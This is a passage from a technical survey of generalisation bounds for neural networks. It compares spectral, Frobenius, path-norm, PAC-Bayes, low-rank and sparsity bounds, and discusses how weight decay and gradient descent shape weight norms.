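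The spectral norms matter when we stack the layers. The inputs of layer j have length at most B·S₁…S_{j−1}, and the later layers magnify an error made in layer j by at most S_{j+1}…S_L. If layer j may contribute δ_j to the final error, ln N for its cover is about (BS)²(T_j/S_j)²/δ_j². We are free to choose how to divide the total error ε among the layers, and the sum of these terms is smallest when δ_j is proportional to (T_j/S_j)^(2/3), which produces the unusual exponents in the bound. If all L ratios equal q, each layer gets ε/L and the sum is L³q²(BS/ε)², so the bound grows as L^(3/2).

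### PAC-Bayes: how much noise can the weights bear?

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) proved a similar bound by a different method in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a network with random noise u added to its trained weights w. It compares the distribution of w + u with a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before anyone sees the data. In the form stated by Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

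average error on new data ≤ average training error + 2√( (2KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

Both averages include the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of w + u is from the prior. If both distributions are normal with variance σ² for every weight, and the prior is centred at zero, then KL = |w|²/(2σ²), where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises. More noise reduces KL but may make the predictions less accurate.

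A second version covers the network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then the network's error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, plus 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

It remains to find how much noise is allowed. If the noise matrix added to each layer has a spectral norm |U_j| of at most S_j/L, the output changes by at most

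e · BS · ( |U₁|/S₁ + … + |U_L|/S_L )

Since the ReLU is homogeneous, we can first rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm. With probability at least 1/2, every noise matrix has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Choosing σ so that the output changes by at most γ/4 gives

KL = 16e² ln(4Lh) · (BS/γ)² · L²h · ( M₁²/S₁² + … + M_L²/S_L² )

The bound has a factor of L² because the noise from the L layers adds up, and a factor of h because a wider noise matrix has a larger spectral norm. The right noise level σ depends on the trained weights, so the proof applies the theorem to each value in a grid, much as the norm-based proofs use a sequence of norm limits.

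Apart from constants and logarithms, the covering bound is never larger than the PAC-Bayes bound, which is the square root of this expression, divided by √n. Hölder's inequality bounds the sum with exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in the covering bound by L times the square root of the sum of (T_j/S_j)². By Cauchy–Schwarz, T_j is at most √h·M_j, and substituting this gives the PAC-Bayes bound.

Part of the dependence on width comes from converting a bound for noisy networks into one for a single fixed network. Biggs and Guedj (2022) proved a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that uses Frobenius norms with no extra factor of the width. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, this bound covers only two smooth activations and averages the training error over noisy networks, while versions for a single fixed network depend on the width again.

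Yi and colleagues allow different weights to receive different amounts of noise. Suppose two weights have size 1, and a change in the second affects the output a tenth as much as the same change in the first. Suppose also that the noise variances must satisfy σ₁² + 0.01σ₂² ≤ 1, which limits the noise's effect on the output. If the variances are equal, KL is at least 1.01. With σ₁² ≈ 0.91 and σ₂² ≈ 9.1, and a prior with the same variances, KL is about 0.61. Yi and colleagues use a sensitivity matrix to describe how noise in each layer's weights affects the output, and derive an explicit formula for the noise that minimises KL. Different assumptions about the matrix give bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. These bounds include several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds as special cases, and Yi and colleagues report that the new ones are comparable or tighter.

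### When do the spectral bounds win?

Suppose again that each layer has r singular values equal to 1, and that it copies r coordinates of its input and sets the rest to zero, so that T_j = r. The table gives the factors that multiply B/(γ√n) for ten such layers of width 1,024, without constants, logarithms or the effect of several outputs.

| Rank r | Frobenius: √L · r^(L/2) | Covering: L^(3/2) · r | PAC-Bayes: L^(3/2) · √(rh) |
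|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,012 |
| 2 | 101 | 63 | 1,431 |
| 10 | 316,228 | 316 | 3,200 |

For rank 1, the Frobenius bound is the best at every depth. For rank 2, the covering bound is better than the Frobenius bound at nine or more layers, and the PAC-Bayes bound is better than it at twenty or more. For rank 10, these thresholds fall to three layers for the covering bound and six for the PAC-Bayes bound.

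The covering bound also depends on how the matrix is oriented. A rotation can spread the same singular values evenly over all h rows. This raises T_j from r to √(rh), and the covering bound then matches the PAC-Bayes column exactly. If every spectral norm is 2 instead of 1, every entry in the table is multiplied by 1,024.

Golowich and colleagues emphasise that both bounds depend strongly on network size even in the best case. T_j and M_j are never smaller than S_j, so the covering bound is at least of order BS√(L³/n)/γ, and the PAC-Bayes bound is at least √h times that. With BS/γ = 1 and 50,000 examples, the first reaches 1 at about 37 layers, and the second reaches 1 at about five layers if the width is 512.

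Replacing one layer by a rank-one matrix also gives a version of the covering bound that does not contain L. If the ratios T_j/S_j and the products of the layers' Schatten p-norms are bounded, this version falls as n^(−1/(2 + 3p)) for p ≥ 1. The fastest rate is n^(−1/5), at p = 1, where halving the bound requires 32 times as many examples.

### The path norm

Rescaling a single hidden neuron can change the Frobenius product of a ReLU network without changing its function, but it leaves the path norm unchanged. For one hidden layer and one output, with incoming weight vectors w_j and outgoing weights a_j, it is

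Φ = |a₁||w₁| + … + |a_h||w_h|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Φ ≤ √(a₁² + … + a_h²) · √(|w₁|² + … + |w_h|²) = M

The two sides are equal when |a_j| is proportional to |w_j|, and we can always rescale the neurons to achieve this. The path norm is therefore the smallest Frobenius product among all rescalings of the network. In the earlier example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and output weights 1 and 2, the path norm is 3 + 2√41, or about 15.8. Rescaling one neuron raised the Frobenius product from 15.8 to 61 but did not change the path norm.

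If the width is unlimited, limiting Φ to a given value thus gives the same class of two-layer functions as limiting M to that value. The path norm helps when we evaluate a trained network, because its neurons may be badly balanced.

For deeper networks, we multiply the absolute weights along each route from the first hidden layer to the output, then multiply by the length of the weight vector entering the unit where the route starts. Φ is the sum of these products over all routes. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz at each layer shows again that Φ ≤ M, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose the first matrix passes on ten coordinates, the next eight copy them, and the output multiplies each by 1/√10 and adds the results. Then Φ = √10, or about 3.2, while M = 10^(9/2), or about 31,600.

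The peeling argument works for the path norm as well. We first rescale every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have an absolute sum of 1 (or length 1 in the first layer). All of Φ is then in the output weights, whose absolute sum is Φ. The signed sum of any neuron's input is now a weighted combination of the signed sums of single neurons in the layer below, so its absolute value cannot exceed the largest of theirs. Each ReLU again costs a factor of 2 inside the exponential, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 1 gives

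R ≤ BΦ · ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) / √n

For a ReLU network with one output, the path-norm bound is never worse than the bound in Theorem 1, but it can still be large when the spectral norms are small. If the hidden matrices have entries of 1/√h with random signs, each matrix has a spectral norm of about 2 but multiplies the path norm by √h, because the path norm doesn't account for cancellation between positive and negative weights.

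### From path norms to norms of functions

Many networks can represent the same function, so we can take the smallest path norm among them, with no limit on width. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* builds its theory on this idea. It starts from a set of linear functions. For each further layer, it applies the activation and takes weighted combinations in which the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which we must enlarge the final set to include it. For ReLU networks, the path norm is an upper bound on this norm.

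The sum of squared weights does not give a norm of this kind for deep networks. Multiplying every layer by 2 multiplies the function by 2^L but the sum of squares by only 4. A limit on that sum therefore allows a deep network's function to grow much faster than the sum itself. The variation norm removes this effect, so it can show what depth adds beyond repeated rescaling.

For ReLU functions of a single variable, depth adds very little when the variation norm is limited, because networks of any depth belong to a fixed enlargement of the corresponding two-layer class. This is consistent with well-known constructions in which depth creates rapid oscillations, because those networks have large variation norms. For example, composing a tent-shaped function of slope 2 with itself k times produces 2^(k−1) teeth with only a few neurons per layer, but the slope is then 2^k, and the variation norm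 must grow at least in proportion to the slope. In higher dimensions, the same result implies that functions of limited norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any line.

The theory also applies to non-homogeneous activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, although the constants that relate the two norms may grow exponentially with depth. If we fit n examples with a penalty on the variation norm, some ReLU network of finite width is optimal. If that network has L layers, its l-th hidden layer needs at most n^(L−l) neurons. For example, the first hidden layer needs at most n neurons in a two-layer network and at most n² in a three-layer network.

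### Distance from the initial weights

All the norms so far measure distance from zero, but training starts from random weights. Suppose a layer starts as the random-sign matrix of width 1,024 used earlier, with a Frobenius norm of 32 and a spectral norm of about 2. If training adds a matrix of Frobenius norm 2, the layer's Frobenius norm stays between 30 and 34, and most of it does not depend on the data. At a width of 102,400, the initial Frobenius norm would be 320, and the norm of the change could still be 2.

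For a linear predictor, the starting point has no effect on complexity. If w lies within distance D of a fixed vector w₀, the largest signed sum is w₀·v + D|v|. The average of w₀·v over the random signs is zero, so only the D|v| term contributes. Several bounds for networks use the same idea. In the covering bound, we can subtract a fixed matrix from W_j before computing T_j, but not before computing S_j. In PAC-Bayes, centring the prior on the initial weights replaces |w|² in the KL term with the squared distance from those weights.

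However, neither method gives a size-independent bound from the Frobenius distance alone. As mentioned earlier, Magen and Shamir obtain one in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* for a single hidden layer with a smooth activation. Let S₀ be the spectral norm of the initial matrix, D the limit on the Frobenius distance from it and M₂ the length of the output weights. The activation has slope at most 1, and its slope changes at a rate of at most μ. When BD is at least 2, reducing R to ε takes on the order of

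( 1 + B·M₂·( S₀ + (1 + μ)·D·(1 + S₀B) ) )² / ε²

examples, up to logarithms. With B = M₂ = μ = 1, S₀ = 2 and D = 2, the expression in the outer brackets is 15 at any width. For the ReLU, μ is infinite because the slope jumps at zero, so the theorem does not apply. Magen and Shamir cite an earlier bound for general element-wise activations that still depends on the logarithms of the width and the input dimension.

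No such bound exists when an arbitrary Lipschitz function f follows the weight matrix. The proof uses two codes. The initial matrix turns the i-th input into a code for the number i, and a change of Frobenius norm at most 1 adds a code for the complete list of labels. The fixed function f maps both codes to the i-th label, so the class can produce every labelling of any number of points. If the matrix starts at zero, the norm limit applies to both codes, and the class can produce every labelling of only a finite number of points.

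A variant of this example shows that uniform convergence can fail even when learning is easy. Magen and Shamir consider linear predictors with many outputs and a convex loss that changes at most ρ times as fast as the outputs. For inputs of length at most 1, one pass of stochastic gradient descent has an expected excess risk of at most Dρ/√n relative to the best matrix within distance D, whatever the dimensions. Yet the class can fit arbitrary labels on any number of points if the matrix is large enough. A guarantee for every matrix in the class is therefore impossible, even though the matrix found by training predicts well.

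### Low rank: between norms and parameter counts

Bounds that count parameters depend only logarithmically on the norms. For a network with L layers of width h, they are of order L·h/√n, since there are about Lh² weights and the bound contains another factor of √L. These bounds do not contradict the lower bound of order BM/√n on R, because that lower bound applies to the network's outputs and not to a bounded loss.

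Ledent, Alves and Lei combine the two approaches in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. They split each matrix at a singular-value threshold τ. The part with singular values above τ has low rank, so it has few free parameters and a small cover. The rest may have many parameters, but its Frobenius norm is at most τ√h, so a norm-based cover is small. Raising τ shrinks the first cover and enlarges the second.

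To count the singular values above τ, they use the Schatten p-norm for p between 0 and 2. (Below p = 1 it is no longer a true norm.) This leads to a soft version of the rank,

r_j = sum over i of (σᵢ/S_j)^p

where σᵢ are the singular values of layer j. At p = 0 it is the ordinary rank, and at p = 2 it is M_j²/S_j². For a matrix of size 1,024 with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r_j is 1,024 at p = 0, about 63 at p = 1/2 and 7.5 at p = 1.

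With the same p for every layer, the gap is at most of order

(1/√n) · √L · (L·BS/γ)^(p/(p+2)) · √( sum over j of r_j^(2/(p+2)) · (2h)^(1+p/(p+2)) )

plus a term of order √(L³/n) and a confidence term, again without logarithms. At p = 0 the norms disappear, and each layer contributes 2h times its rank instead of h². For ten layers of width 1,024 and rank 10, this lowers the order of the required sample from about 10⁸ to about 2 × 10⁶.

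A larger p reduces the soft rank but brings back the spectral product. Suppose all ten layers have the singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Including the factor with BS/γ, each layer contributes about 2.1 million to the sum at p = 0. At p = 1, this falls to about 0.46 million if BS/γ = 1, but rises to about 47 million if BS/γ = 1,024, in which case p = 0 is better. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so we can choose the best one for each layer after training. A second version of the theorem replaces the product of spectral norms up to each layer with the greatest length of that layer's inputs on the training data, which is usually much smaller.

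Ledent and colleagues tested whether these bounds grow with unused width. They trained networks with three non-linear hidden layers of 300 to 700 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the width increased, the generalisation gap stayed roughly constant, and their bounds grew more slowly than the others they compared. However, they designed the training to produce low-rank weights, by placing four linear layers before each non-linear one and using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. They also left out constants and logarithms. The experiment shows that the bounds can benefit from low rank, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

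Experiments on CIFAR-10 constrained all spectral norms to 1 and varied the width of the fully connected layers. The best p was often 0 for convolutional layers, which have few weights, and larger for the fully connected ones.

### Sparse connections

A matrix can also be simple because most of its entries are zero. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, apply the same splitting method to individual weights instead of singular values. They count the large weights and measure the small ones with a norm. If most weights are exactly zero, their bound is of order √(L·Z/n), where Z is the number of non-zero weights in the whole network.

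The bound holds even though training decides which weights are non-zero. Suppose a layer of width 1,024 has 10,000 non-zero weights among about a million positions. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose the positions is at most about 57,000, or 5.7 for each non-zero weight. The choice therefore adds only a logarithmic factor to the parameter count.

Low rank and sparsity are different properties. A 1,024 × 1,024 diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal has 1,024 non-zero weights but full rank, so the rank-based bound counts about a million parameters. For a rank-one matrix of the same size with no zero entries, the rank-based count is of order 1,000 and the sparsity-based count is about a million. Nong and Ledent use this comparison to explain why neither the rank-based bound nor the sparsity-based bound always beats the other.

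The experiment used networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, with a penalty that encourages sparse weights. Both the sparse and the rank-based bounds were much tighter than one based on the full parameter count. As in the low-rank experiment, training encouraged the structure that makes the bound tighter, and the comparison omitted logarithms.

Sparse activations can also give a better bound. Nong and Ledent describe a bound by Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) that replaces √h in the PAC-Bayes result with √h_a, where h_a is the largest number of neurons active in any layer on any training example. With h = 1,024 and h_a = 64, this factor falls from 32 to 8. The inactive neurons must also be far enough from switching on that a small change in the weights would not activate them.

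### The bounds compared

The table gives the factor that multiplies 1/√n in each bound on the generalisation gap, omitting constants, logarithms and confidence terms. The sums run over all L layers, and r_j is the soft rank. The row for distance from the initial weights applies only to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and the path-norm row applies only to networks with a single output.

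| Measure | Factor multiplying 1/√n | Proof method | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product | BM√L/γ | Peeling | Shallow networks, or layers close to rank one |
| Spectral norms and row lengths | (BS/γ)·(Σ (T_j/S_j)^(2/3))^(3/2) | Covering numbers | Deep networks with few large rows per layer |
| Spectral and Frobenius norms | (BS/γ)·L·√(h·Σ M_j²/S_j²) | PAC-Bayes | Deep, narrow networks of moderate rank |
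| Path norm | BΦ√L/γ | Peeling | Unbalanced neurons, or few strong routes |
| Distance from initial weights | (1 + B·M₂·(S₀ + (1 + μ)·D·(1 + S₀B)))/γ | Rademacher complexity | Wide layers that move little in training |
| Schatten p-norm | √L·(L·BS/γ)^(p/(p+2))·√(Σ r_j^(2/(p+2))·(2h)^(1+p/(p+2))) + L^(3/2) | Covering numbers | Singular values that fall quickly |
| Exact rank | √(L·2h·Σ rank of layer j) | Parameter count | Low rank with large norms |
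| Non-zero weights | √(L·Z) | Parameter count | Sparse weights with large norms |
| All weights | L·h | Parameter count | Small networks with many examples |

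## Does training keep the Frobenius norms small?

The norm-based bounds are useful only if training ends with weights that are small compared with the margins. The bound in Theorem 1, for example, depends on the ratio M/γ, but the proof does not establish how large that ratio will be.

The usual way to keep weights small is weight decay, which adds (λ/2)|w|² to the training loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty and |w|² = |W₁|² + … + |W_L|² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Each step of gradient descent with step size η then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, in addition to making the usual update. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight that does not otherwise affect the training loss halves about every 13,900 steps.

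### From the sum of squares to the product

Weight decay penalises a sum, whereas the bounds contain a product. For a given product M, as noted earlier, the sum is smallest when all L layers have equal norm. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which for the squared layer norms gives

|w|²/L ≥ (|W₁|² · … · |W_L|²)^(1/L) = M^(2/L)

where M is now the product of the norms themselves, not of their limits. The two sides agree when the norms are equal, and in a bias-free ReLU network rescaling the layers can always make them so. Minimising the training loss plus (λ/2)|w|² is therefore the same as minimising the training loss plus (λL/2)·M^(2/L). The argument also works with biases if the penalty leaves them out, as in Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, because we can rescale them along with the layers.

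At the minimum, each neuron is balanced too. Take two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron has incoming weights (6, 8), of length 10, and outgoing weight 0.4. The second has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 9. Then |w|² = 182.2 and M = 90.5. Rescaling whole layers lowers |w|² only to 181.1. Rescaling each neuron until its incoming length equals its outgoing weight makes both equal to 2 for the first neuron and 3 for the second. The function is the same, but |w|² falls to 26 and M falls to 13, which is the path norm, 10 · 0.4 + 1 · 9.

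Training with weight decay moves the network towards this balance. By homogeneity, the gradient of the training loss changes the squared norm of every layer at the same rate, so when the steps are small, only weight decay changes the difference between two layers' squared norms. This difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the step size times the number of steps. With the values of η and λ above, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. Without weight decay, it stays constant.

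In deep networks, however, the penalty barely responds to changes in M. With ten balanced layers, doubling M raises |w|² by only 15%.

### Low rank in linear networks

Many choices of weights give the same function, so to see which functions weight decay favours we need the smallest |w|² for each function. For a network without ReLUs there is an exact formula. The function is then a single matrix A = W_L…W₁ with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions, the theorem quoted in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* gives

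smallest |w|² = L · (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

The sum in brackets is the p-th power of the Schatten p-norm of A, with p = 2/L. We reach the minimum by giving every layer the singular values σ₁^(1/L), σ₂^(1/L), … and lining up the layers' singular directions.

With two layers, the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms that can represent the 2 × 2 identity matrix is 4. For a rank-one matrix whose only non-zero singular value is s, it is 2s, which is smaller if s is below 2. With ten layers, the sums are 20 and 10·s^(1/5), so the rank-one matrix has the smaller sum for any s below 32. For a large number of layers L, the smallest sum is approximately L times the rank, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) points out that the second term matters for training, because the rank has zero derivative almost everywhere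 and so cannot determine the local minima.

The formula also gives the smallest possible product of Frobenius norms for a linear map A with L layers, (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)^(L/2), where the σᵢ are the singular values of A. If r of them equal 1 and the rest are 0, this is r^(L/2), the value that made the Frobenius bound so large for layers of rank r.

ReLU networks have a similar restriction. Ongie and Parhi prove that if the derivative of a function has k singular values with product P over some small region, then any network that computes the function has

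|w|²/L ≥ k · P^(2/(kL))

For example, a function that leaves two coordinates unchanged in some region needs M to be at least 2^(L/2), which is 32 for ten layers.

For L > 2, the smallest product is no longer a norm. The two 2 × 2 matrices with a single 1 in the top-left or bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere each need M = 1. Their average is half the identity, which needs M = 2^(L/2 − 1), or 16 for ten layers. A true norm could not exceed 1 for the average, which is why the Schatten quantity is only a quasi-norm when p < 1. Ongie and Parhi prove the same for ReLU networks with at least two inputs and two outputs. They leave open whether some true norm is equivalent to it up to constant factors.

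### Aligned neurons in two-layer networks

In a two-layer ReLU network, the smallest |w|² over all rescalings is twice the path norm, so weight decay amounts to a penalty of λ(|a₁||w₁| + … + |a_h||w_h|). Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, show that this penalty also aligns neurons. In one of their examples, the training inputs are 0.8 and −0.6, and two neurons with outgoing weight 1 have weight and bias (−1, 1.5) and (1, 1). Both neurons are active on both inputs, and their outputs sum to 2.5 on each. Replacing them with two identical neurons with weight and bias (0, 1.25) gives the same sums and reduces the total length of the weight vectors, including biases, from 3.22 to 2.5.

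More generally, Wang and Lin group neurons by the sign of their outgoing weight and by the training examples on which they are active. At the minimum, all neurons in a group point in the same direction. The penalty then has the form of a group lasso, a standard statistical method that sets whole groups of coefficients to zero. However, the penalty does not limit the number of neurons, because it is the same for one neuron as for fifty parallel neurons with the same combined output.

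Wang and Lin tested this with 100 neurons and 1,000 noisy samples of a cosine wave. With λ = 0.01, the neurons gathered around a few directions within 500 passes through the data and were fully aligned after 10,000. Without a penalty, they showed no clear clusters at the end. Wang and Lin also prove that, for two-layer networks that minimise the penalised loss, the estimation error stops growing once the width exceeds about √(n/(d ln n)) and then stays of order √(d ln n/n).

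### A limit, a penalty or the smallest norm

The bounds on R assume a hard limit on M, but training usually applies a penalty instead. Suppose training finds a network with the lowest possible penalised loss, and let M_w be its norm product. This network also has the lowest possible training loss under a hard limit of M_w, because any network within that limit with a lower training loss would have a lower penalised loss too.

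The converse can fail in deep networks. Take a chain of ten positive weights with product m, and a single training example with input 1 and label 1. Under a limit of 0.5 on the product, the lowest squared loss is at m = 0.5. With weight decay, the penalised loss is

(1 − m)² + 5λ · m^(1/5)

If λ is above about 0.2, the minimum is at m = 0. If λ is smaller, the minimum is between 8/9 and 1, so no value of λ produces m = 0.5. In a chain of two weights, the minimum is at m = 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 2, so m can take any value from 0 to 1.

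A third option is to choose a network with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly. For squared loss, weight decay selects such a network as λ approaches zero. For any positive λ, the norm product under weight decay is no larger than that of the smallest-norm fit. Ongie and Parhi show that hidden layers of width n² are enough to reach the lowest penalised loss at any depth.

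The smallest norm needed to fit the data depends on the labels. Fitting random labels of +1 and −1 requires an average M of at least 1/R, where R is the complexity of the class with M = 1. For ten layers and 50,000 inputs of length at most 1, Theorem 1 implies that this average is at least 47, and this lower bound grows in proportion to √n. True labels may need a much smaller norm, so the norm, unlike the architecture, can distinguish them from random labels.

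### Classification without a penalty

The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularisation still predicted much better than chance, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Gradient descent may itself favour small norms, a tendency known as implicit bias.

For classification, the main result is by Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Their theorem for ReLU networks assumes no biases, a loss that falls exponentially with the margin, and infinitesimally small steps (gradient flow). It also assumes that training at some point reaches a loss so low that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin γ/|w|^L never decreases, where γ is the smallest margin on the training set.

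Since M is at most (|w|²/L)^(L/2), a larger normalised margin lowers the upper limit on M/γ. The weights themselves do not stay small. Lyu and Li show that |w| grows like (ln t)^(1/L), so |w|^L and the margins grow like ln t. The normalised margin can be slow to improve. In their experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant step size. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012.

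The theorem shows that the direction of the weights approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising |w|² while keeping every margin at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be a minimum, so the theorem does not show that training finds the smallest possible M/γ. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares reaching a KKT point to reaching a point where the gradient is zero. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), the KKT point may not even be a local optimum in two-layer ReLU networks.

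A small example shows how training can fail to find the smallest norm. Suppose two inputs of length 1 have the label +1 and are 100° apart. Training starts with two neurons of equal size, each pointing at one input and having a positive outgoing weight. Neither neuron is active on the other's input, so gradient flow lengthens both without turning them. For a margin of 1, this network needs M = 2. A single neuron pointing halfway between the inputs needs only M = 1/cos 50° ≈ 1.56.

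The optimiser also determines which norm is relevant. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to steepest descent in any norm, where each step follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of length in that norm. The weights then approach a KKT point of the margin problem for the same norm, and this point need not have a small Frobenius norm.

### Regression without a penalty

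For linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent started at zero finds exactly the smallest-norm fit. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine how far this remains true with one or two ReLU neurons whose outgoing weights are fixed at +1 or −1. Earlier work showed that gradient flow finds the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are orthogonal, but not always for general inputs, even with a single neuron. A counterexample needs only three examples in three dimensions. In that case, the distance from the starting weights is at most twice the smallest possible.

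For random inputs in very high dimensions, Lai and colleagues prove that gradient descent comes close to the smallest-norm solution but usually does not reach it. With n examples of d coordinates each, where each coordinate has variance 1 and the labels are of similar size, the distance between the two solutions' weight vectors is of order √(n/d). The theorem requires d to be at least of order n². Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples would need about a million coordinates, and the distance would be about 0.03. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 coordinates each, is far from meeting this requirement.

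The gap comes from examples on which a neuron becomes inactive during training. Suppose one neuron starts with weights close to zero but is active on both training inputs, (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1. With η = 0.5, the first step moves the weights to about (0.5, −0.5). The neuron is now inactive on the second input, so that input's gradient is zero and the second weight stays at −0.5. The first weight rises to 1. Training therefore ends near (1, −0.5), while the smallest-norm solution is (1, 0). Both solutions output 1 and 0 on the training inputs, but on the new input (0, −1) the trained neuron outputs 0.5 and the smallest-norm solution outputs 0.

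The theorem also assumes starting weights that make every neuron active on every example. In simulations of a single neuron with random starting weights, Lai and colleagues found that if the neuron was inactive on a positively labelled example at the start, it stayed inactive on that example. Training then ended in a local minimum that did not fit the example.

### Changing one training example

Even if training found the smallest-norm network, that network might depend heavily on individual examples. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example rarely changes its prediction on a new input by more than a small amount ε. Stability is another way to get a small generalisation gap.

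El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, give conditions under which the smallest-norm network is stable. They assume that:

- some network with at most L layers, each of Frobenius norm at most m, fits the data;
- the k-th layer of the smallest-norm network is close to rank one;
- the number that the first k − 1 layers pass on through this layer is stable to within ε, where ε shrinks as a power of n.

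If the k-th layer has rank exactly one and n is large enough, the prediction of the whole network changes by at most

(1 + 8m^(2L − k + 1)) · ε

with the same probability. For ten layers with k = 9, the factor in front of ε is about 72 for m = 1.2 and about 33,000 for m = 2.

The proof uses the fact that a rank-one layer passes on a single number. Since the network has no biases, the later layers can only multiply that number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The networks before and after the replacement both fit the remaining training examples, so their constants must be similar. If the number were close to zero on the training data, the later layers would need large weights to reach the labels, which the smallest-norm condition prevents.

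El Harzli and colleagues also construct an unstable network with three layers of weights and two training examples, (1/2, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. The smallest-norm network outputs 1 at (1/2, 0). Replacing the first example with (1/4, 0), also labelled +1, raises the output at (1/2, 0) to 2. Before the replacement, the second layer's Frobenius norm was only 16% larger than its spectral norm, so even a moderate departure from rank one can make a network unstable. But the example does not extend to large samples. Doubling the input of a bias-free network doubles its output, so no such network can fit a sample that contains both (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 0) with label +1.

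The positive result assumes that the early layers are stable, which El Harzli and colleagues do not prove. They also assume access to the smallest-norm network, citing Lyu and Li for the claim that gradient flow converges to it. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only convergence to a KKT point, and it concerns margins rather than an exact fit to the labels.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a more general reason why small norms might help. The Kolmogorov complexity C of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to a memory that grows with each step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ and has limited size. Despite the equals sign in the title, the theorem says that the smallest sum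 of squared weights is approximately

δ² · C / log₂ C

with a ratio that tends to 1 as C grows. For a program of a million bits, this corresponds to about 50,000 weights of size δ.

Each non-zero weight contributes at least δ² to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. Listing the positions of N such weights takes about N log₂ N bits, which gives a short program for simulating the network. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit to read and run it.

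The theorem does not apply to feedforward ReLU networks with real-valued weights, because their layers can be rescaled freely. With fixed precision, dividing a layer by 10 could push its weights below δ. The theorem also concerns the smallest network for a function, not the one that training finds. For networks that fit all n training examples exactly, Musat derives an error bound of about N log₂ N / n, where N is now the sum of squared weights and δ = 1. For N = 50,000, this bound is below 1 only if n is more than about 780,000.

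### Current optimisers and normalisation layers

The equivalence between weight decay and the norm product assumes plain gradient descent on a penalised loss. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a different optimiser, AdamW, as the standard for pretraining. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size but applies weight decay without this division, so training no longer minimises the training loss plus (λ/2)|w|². If a weight's gradient stays constant, AdamW moves the weight by about η per step however small the gradient is, while weight decay removes ηλ times the weight. The weight stops growing at a size of 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, this would allow a 512 × 512 matrix to reach a Frobenius norm of 5,120.

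Weight decay also changes training in ways that its effect on the norms does not explain. Saether and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images by plain gradient descent, with a step size of 0.02 and a decay strength of 0.02. They measured the largest curvature of the loss, which usually rises during training to a level set by the step size. The standard estimate of that level was 99.98, but the curvature settled at about 80. Stronger decay in this range did not harm the test loss.

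Normalisation layers break the equivalence more directly. They rescale the preceding layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by 0.1 leaves the function unchanged even if no other weights change. Doing this in ten layers divides M by 10¹⁰. We therefore can't infer anything about the function from a small M, and weight decay can lower the penalty without making the function simpler.

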